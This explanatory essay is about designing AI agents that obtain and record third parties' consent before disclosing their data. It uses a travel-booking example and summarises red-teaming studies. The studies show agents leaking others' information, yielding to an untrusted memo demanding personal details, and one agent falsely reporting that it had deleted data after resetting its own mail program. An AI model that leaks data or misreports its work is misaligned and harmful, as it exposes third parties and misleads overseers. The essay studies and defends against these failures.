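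Each act has a fallback that requires less verification. Ben can enter his passport number himself, and Dev can ask the hotel for a fridge without giving a reason. If Carla doesn't pay, the agent can look for a refundable room. The receptionist can refuse the transcript and still take the booking.

If the airline needed the daughter's passport number, the last entry would change, and the agent should ask Carla to approve that disclosure with a passkey or a code, as it would for Ben's number. A code would help show that Carla had answered, but Larkspur would still rely on Ana's knowledge that Carla is the girl's mother. If the agent worked for a stranger to Carla, it would need other evidence of the relationship, such as a birth certificate, or it could let Carla give the number to the airline herself.

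## Making agents ask, and recording and withdrawing consent

These methods help only if the agent stops to use one. Even if Larkspur built a good approval page for Ben, its agent could still copy his passport number from Ana's inbox into the airline's form because the form had a field for it. In recent tests, agents often passed on information about other people and almost never asked first.

### Whether agents ask unprompted

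Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can see only the public staff directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security, which can open the full record. The employee is allowed to see only the public fields. The specialist has a tool for asking the assistant questions, and each use of the tool returns the employee's identity and the fields they are allowed to see.

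The researchers ran this 90 times across ten models. The specialists used the tool in six runs, making eight calls, all after the specialist had opened the record. They asked about business matters, such as which fiscal year applied, but never asked who the employee was or what the employee was allowed to see. The replies included the employee's permissions anyway, but no specialist acted on them. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs.

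The set-up was deliberately vulnerable. The employee's permissions weren't sent with the question, the specialists were told to trust internal colleagues and answer fully, and nothing limited which fields they could read. The restricted fields were relevant to the question. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, so a model had no particular reason to expect an answer about permissions. The 70 runs therefore can't be used to estimate how often real office agents leak restricted information, but they do show that agents can't be relied on to notice by themselves that they need to ask.

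In the HR runs, the models never revealed the person's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30. They seem to have withheld what people usually consider secret, without checking what this employee was allowed to see. When Ma and colleagues changed the system to pass the employee's permissions along with the question, nothing leaked in 20 new runs with one model. All 20 still produced an answer, although an answer only had to contain a relevant keyword to count as useful.

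Agents can sometimes explain afterwards what they should have done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, chat access and long-term memory, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Ash, published an account of its first week that named six researchers. When one of them complained, Ash replied, "I should have asked for your consent."

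Another agent in the study refused to give a stranger a social security number from its owner's email, but handed over the whole email, including the number, when the stranger asked for that instead. In a similar test, Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

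### Web forms that request other people's details

Ana's agent will spend much of its time filling in forms. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a form requires a detail the user hasn't supplied. The user gives the agent a short summary with everything else it needs. The missing detail is somewhere the agent can open but has no permission to use, such as an order history or a contact list. The website also has optional fields, with text suggesting that extra details would be helpful, but it contains no hidden instructions.

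The agents had four tasks: applying for a job, returning a product, booking travel and completing a medical intake form. They ran on BrowserUse, DoBrowser and Agent-E, three frameworks that let a model operate a browser. The six main models, all of which now have successors, were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Cheong and colleagues invented all the people and websites, and ran each combination ten times.

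They define third-party disclosure as revealing information about anyone other than the user, such as a reference, a travel companion or a relative. For each task, they listed the details about other people that an agent could reveal and measured the share it submitted. They averaged this share only over runs in which the agent completed the task.

In the first experiment, the agents used BrowserUse and had permission to use all the materials, so nothing was missing. The researchers compared an ordinary form with one that had the same fields but added the encouraging text:

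| Task | Third-party disclosure, ordinary form | With encouraging text |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | Near zero | 8% to 33%, depending on the model |
| Product return | 0% | 33%, 63% and 76% for three models, 0% for the other three |
| Travel booking | 0% to 82% | 71% to 100% |
| Medical intake | 89% to 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives a range of 33.3% to 76% for product returns, which leaves out the three models that disclosed nothing. Those zeros are weak evidence of restraint, because the measure counts only completed returns, and the three models completed the return in only six, two and one of their ten runs.

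The medical figures should also be read with care, because Cheong and colleagues count every optional field as unauthorized, even though patients routinely name an emergency contact and most relatives would expect it. A shop processing a shoe return has no comparable reason to learn the name of someone else in the household.

When the researchers removed a required detail from the summary, third-party disclosure averaged 38.6% across the three frameworks. DoBrowser reached 96% on travel bookings. Agent-E stayed below 7% on three of the four tasks, but it completed at most a fifth of its runs on any task, so it had few chances to make a disclosure that counted.

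In the job application, three models invented a plausible email address in every run instead of looking for the real one. If an agent made up Ben's passport number in the same way, his real number would stay private, but his booking would be ruined.

Giving the agent complete information doesn't reliably reduce disclosure. It did in most tasks, but in travel booking several models disclosed more when nothing was missing, because they went on to fill in the optional fields.

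### Instructions and last-minute checks

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent what it may do. Cheong and colleagues gave the agents written rules that listed the permitted sources and fields and told them to leave everything else blank. The paper states that disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks, but this looks like a slip. Under these rules, agents completed 29.8% of runs, and 23.3% of all runs were both complete and free of unauthorized disclosure. The share of completed runs with a disclosure is therefore

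1 − 23.3/29.8 ≈ 22%.

The 77% matches the share of all runs that were either incomplete or not clean, including the many that simply failed. Without the rules, the same calculation gives 75% or 80%, depending on which of the paper's two completion rates is used. These figures cover the user's own data as well as other people's. The rules seem to have worked better than the paper suggests, but agents that followed them finished fewer tasks.

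Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. They gave five models a user's age, gender, income and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. The models also saw a memo from an untrusted source that pressed for these personal details. The strongest version claimed that a compliance manager had made them mandatory. With no visible privacy rule, the models copied at least one detail into the offer in 66.7% of sessions. With the strictest rule, which explicitly took priority over such memos, they still did so in 26.7%. The two DeepSeek models stopped disclosing details under that rule, but the three Claude models disclosed at least one in 8 of 18 sessions.

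The data belonged to the user and never left the researchers' computer, but the result matters for Ben too. A builder can't assume that an instruction about other people's privacy will work equally well with a different model. A monitor also has to inspect the data the agent is about to send, because the agent's explanations may not reveal a leak. The DeepSeek models leaked data in 26 sessions, and the researchers' keyword search never found them describing an exception to the rule.

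Cheong and colleagues tested such a check. Just before the agent submitted a form, a separate model compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from the summary. Third-party disclosure fell by almost 97%, from 43.9% to 1.4%, and disclosure of the user's own data fell by about 96%. The completion rate stayed at 65%. The test covered three models on one framework.

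Completion stayed the same because the check lets every required field through. This also meant the check couldn't remove the sensitive details that GPT-5.4 sometimes put into required fields. A larger problem for third parties is that the check compares the form with what the user provided. It would let Ben's passport number through if Ana's summary contained it or if the airline required it, without anyone looking for Ben's consent.

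### Loyalty to the principal and respect for everyone else

A model that gets better at keeping its principal's secrets won't necessarily treat other people better. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested thirteen models as representatives in conversations such as a used-car sale, where the buyer tries to find out the seller's lowest price. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate on customers' behalf. Nine models failed at most about 20% of the tests. Three failed 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. Better prompts and further training could reduce leaks or refusals, but no version did well on both.

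Only one of the six kinds of failure that Li and Shi counted involves revealing other people's confidences, for example by naming the witnesses to an incident, and none covers misleading the counterparty. An agent could therefore do very well on this test and still lie to Robb's buyer about whether Robb was at home.

Li and Shi prompt the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger it can't verify, to regard their urgency as a negotiating tactic, and to let nothing they say override the principal's instructions. This is good advice for selling a car, but if Ana's agent followed it while writing to Ben, it might also treat "please don't send my number" as a tactic.

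Training can create the same conflict. According to Li and Shi, Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but scammers could fool it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

Developers' published rules give a model duties to people it doesn't work for. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants Claude to behave, calls these people non-principals. Claude should treat their instructions as information rather than orders, but still care about their wellbeing. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. It also shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's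 behalf.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to instructions found in emails, web pages or tool results. It restricts the disclosure of private information about people. Under the Spec, an agent should also work within an agreed scope, which includes the side effects it may cause and when it must pause for approval. But the agent agrees that scope with the people it works for, and Ben isn't one of them.

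Neither document sets out how an agent should get Ben's consent. Anthropic's rule against deceiving third parties would stop Claude from lying to him, but Claude could send his number to the airline without lying.

A builder also has to distinguish Ben's instructions from his decisions about consent. The agent doesn't have to obey if he writes "book the other hotel", because Ana decides what it books, but it must comply if he writes "don't use my passport number", because that decision is his. A system that labels every incoming message as untrusted could treat both the same way, so replies to consent requests need their own route to the code that records them.

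### A gate outside the model

Since neither instructions nor training can guarantee that an agent will ask, ordinary code should decide whether it may proceed. The model proposes an act, and a gate between the model and its tools allows or blocks it. Dong and colleagues write the rule for such a gate as allow(s, d, p, r, f), where s is the data's source, d the data, p the purpose, r the recipient and f the field the data would go into. Ben's number might be allowed in the passport field of Solano Air's booking form but not in the form's "notes" field.

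For third-party consent, the gate also needs to know whose data or money is involved. It could work in four steps:

1. **Classify the act.** The builder lists in advance which tools, recipients and kinds of data affect other people, and sets a minimum identity check for each. The gate treats anything that isn't on the list as needing consent.
2. **Look for permission.** The gate checks whether a contract, a law or an established practice already allows the act. If not, it looks for a consent record from the affected person.
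3. **Compare the record with the act.** Every part has to match.
4. **Act, ask or stop.** The gate lets the act through if the record covers it. It asks if consent could make the act acceptable and the person hasn't refused. Otherwise it stops.

The comparison in the third step can be written as

covers = (x = x₀) ∧ (d ∈ D) ∧ (r ∈ R) ∧ (p = p₀) ∧ (t₁ ≤ t < t₂) ∧ (v ≥ v₀) ∧ ¬w.

Here x is the affected person and x₀ is the person who consented. D, R and p₀ are the data, recipients and purpose they agreed to. The consent runs from t₁ to t₂, and t is the current time. The person passed a check of strength v, and the builder requires at least v₀. w is true if they have withdrawn consent.

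Suppose Ben has agreed to the request for his passport number, and Larkspur has set his consent to run from noon to 1 pm on Thursday, which leaves time to retry a failed connection:

| What the model proposes | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the number to Solano Air at 12:05 on Thursday | Everything matches | Act |
| Send it to the hotel as well | The hotel isn't among the recipients | Ask Ben |
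| Send it to Solano at 3 pm because the site was down | The consent has expired | Ask Ben |
| Send it to Solano at 12:05 after Ben has withdrawn | w is true | Stop |
| Phone Solano and pretend to be Ben | Ben's consent can't make this acceptable | Stop |

Classifying the act is the hardest step. Disclosures are easier to spot in a form's labelled fields, but an agent can also mention Dev's insulin in the middle of a friendly email, where a simple filter could easily miss it. Ma and colleagues planted unique codes in the restricted records, but a search for those codes found only 32 of the 70 leaks because the agents had often paraphrased. A search for a list of typical phrases found 64.

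Limiting what the model can read is therefore safer. If Larkspur's software extracts only the dates from the friends' chat, the model can't repeat the remark about Dev's health. Information the model does need still requires a gate before sending. Ana's approval at that point is a poor substitute, as Cheong and colleagues point out, because the agent has already opened the sources and she sees a form that looks finished.

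The gate also shouldn't accept the model's account of its purpose. Code can take the purpose from the booking the agent is working on, so the model can't relabel a marketing form as part of the trip. The gate must also hold the passwords and access tokens itself. Otherwise, an agent that can run any command on its machine, like those Shapira and colleagues tested, could bypass the gate.

A strict gate will leave more tasks unfinished, at least for a while. Most benchmarks would count it as a failure if Ana's agent stopped to wait for Ben, so a builder who optimises for completed tasks will tend to weaken the gate unless agents also get credit for stopping when they should.

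### What to keep in a consent record

The gate needs a consent record to check, and Larkspur may later need that record to prove that Ben agreed. ISO/IEC TS 27560, an international technical specification published in 2023, describes a common structure for consent records. Each record has a header that identifies it and sections on the data processing, the organisations involved, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. The specification also describes a consent receipt, which is a copy of the record for the person who consented.

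The specification deals with personal data in general. An agent's builder should also record who the principal is, how the agent verified the reply and what conditions the person added. Ben's record might contain:

| Field | Ben's record |
|---|---|
| Record number and format version | A random number that reveals nothing about Ben |
| Person | An internal identifier linked to his chat account |
| Who asked | Larkspur's agent, for Ana |
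| What he saw | The exact text of the request and the approval page |
| Data | "Passport number", without the number itself |
| Recipient and purpose | Solano Air, to issue his ticket for 14 May |
| Period | Thursday, 12:00 to 13:00 |
| Conditions | Larkspur keeps no copy |
| Verification | A code texted to a number that Ana confirmed, entered on the first attempt |
| How to withdraw | A reply in the chat, or a link that works without an account |
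| Events | The times at which Larkspur asked, Ben allowed it and the agent sent the number |

Software should fill in the record's status from Ben's own answer. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager said he was personally inclined to support a discount, although the committee in charge had not approved it. Agents then passed this along through summaries, a customer database and an email. Of the first summaries the researchers could assess, 94% dropped the manager's hedge. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

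The decision most often changed in the customer database's status field, because none of the field's four options meant "inclined to agree". Adding more fields didn't help. With them, 12 of 30 runs ended in a false email, compared with 9 of 30 before, though the difference is too small to mean much. When two versions of the decision conflicted, the agents chose the more definite-sounding one in 41 of 50 cases.

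If Carla writes "sounds lovely, let me check my budget", an agent could record this as "Carla: confirmed". The status field therefore needs options for "no answer yet", "agreed in part" and "refused" as well as "agreed". The record should also keep her own words, so that anyone can check the status against them.

Detailed records also put privacy at risk. A record that Dev allowed Larkspur to tell the hotel about his insulin reveals his condition to anyone who can read it. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. They suggest keeping routine data separate from evidence, limiting who can see each, and disclosing only the part a dispute requires.

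For Dev, Larkspur could encrypt the exact sentence he approved and leave only "one disclosure to the hotel, allowed" in the ordinary log. It shouldn't rely on a plain hash to hide data like Ben's passport number, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, which a laptop can try in minutes.

Deciding what to record about refusals is harder. Larkspur has to record that Ben said no, or the agent may ask him again next week, but a permanent file of everything Ana's friends have refused would be intrusive. A short entry naming the request and the answer is enough, and Larkspur can delete it once the trip is over. It may need to keep evidence of consent until Ben can no longer bring a legal claim, but it doesn't need to keep the rest of the conversation.

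A receipt gives Ben his own record of what he agreed to. Otherwise, the company that wanted his agreement has the only record. If Larkspur signs the receipt, Ben can also show that it promised not to keep a copy of his number.

### When Ben changes his mind

On Thursday at 11:40, Ben writes in the chat, "Actually, I'd rather do the passport bit myself." The agent shouldn't ask him for a code. A false withdrawal takes at most a few minutes of Ben's time, whereas a false consent can't be undone, so it makes sense to require good evidence of consent but very little evidence of withdrawal.

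Larkspur's code marks the consent as withdrawn and cancels the job scheduled for noon, and the agent confirms this to Ben. Larkspur also has to tell any other agent that has received the permission. Jenkins and colleagues warn that otherwise that agent may keep acting as if the consent were still in force.

If the gate checks Ben's consent at 11:55 and sends the number at noon, it will miss a message he writes at 11:59:58. The gate should process any waiting replies first, then check the record and send the number as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

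Now suppose he writes at 12:10 instead, when Solano already has the number. Under the GDPR, his withdrawal doesn't make the earlier disclosure unlawful, but Larkspur can no longer rely on his consent for anything further. It must not send the number again or save it for Ana's next trip. By this time, several copies may exist:

| Where the number is | What Larkspur can do |
|---|---|
| The conversation the model is working from | End the session and start a new one without the number |
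| The agent's memory, drafts and logs | Delete it |
| Backups | Make sure that restoring one doesn't bring the number back into use, and let old backups expire |
| Ana's inbox | Leave her email alone, but block the agent from using the number |
| Solano Air | Pass on Ben's request and give him the airline's contact details |

Solano decides for itself what to do with the number. Many countries require airlines to send them passengers' passport details before international flights, so if Ben is still travelling, Solano will probably keep the number or need it again. If he cancels his ticket, he has a better case for deletion. When Larkspur erases Ben's data at his request, the GDPR generally requires it to inform everyone it sent the data to, in this case only Solano, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

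An agent can claim to have deleted more than it has. When the researcher complained about the post that named him, Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone. Another researcher noticed that Ash could still identify him. The conversation was still in its working context. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, someone asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own mail program, which cut off its access to the account, and reported success. Its owner could still see the email on the provider's server.

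Larkspur's confirmation to Ben should therefore come from code that has checked each location, and it should mention any copies that remain. For example, it could say, "We've deleted our copies. Solano Air received your number at 12:04 and still has it." This is less comforting than "all gone", but Ben learns from it what he still has to do.

### Notice and a way to complain

Ben can withdraw because the agent asked him. Someone the agent never asked may not know that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public sources about agents, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards they described clearly. Forty clearly described which tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described how the system recorded its actions. Only two clearly described a way to repair the effects of an action, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. That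 source was about designing contestable AI in general and didn't describe a working agent.

The survey covers only what developers and researchers have made public, and a single person did the coding, so companies may have safeguards that it missed. But its explanation is convincing. Developers keep logs to fix errors and measure performance, and they give users controls because users are their customers. An affected outsider has no account, no access to the log and no reference number for the action. Many systems can also retry a failed step, but resending a false message only makes things worse for the person who received it.

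In the study's example, a customer asks an airline's service agent to change a booking that includes other travellers. The agent checks the airline's policy, makes the change and records every step. Even though it follows the rules, if it never checks whether the customer is allowed to decide for the others, one of them can lose a seat and have no obvious way to object.

Robb's buyer could also give Robb a bad rating, but had no way to tell Meta that its agent had misled him. A builder could fix much of this by putting a short link in every message the agent sends to an outsider. The link would open a page showing what the agent did that involved this person, whom it was acting for, which company is responsible and how to object. The page shouldn't show Ana's other plans, and it should work without an account. The company has to send a separate notice to people the agent affects without writing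 to them, such as someone whose details it gives to a hotel.

An agent shouldn't judge complaints about itself. After an agent called Ash apologised for naming a researcher, the researcher tested it by rejecting each remedy it offered and demanding a bigger one. Ash eventually agreed to leave the chat server, but its owner told it to stay. Agents can also wrongly dismiss a complaint as a negotiating tactic. An agent can safely take a few fixed steps immediately, such as stopping further messages or taking down a post. A person at the company with the power to correct records and pay compensation should handle the rest.

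Some complaints will be about money. If the agent commits Carla to a €280 share without asking her and the hotel won't refund it, explaining what went wrong won't help her much. Larkspur should repay her first and then work out with Ana who bears the cost.
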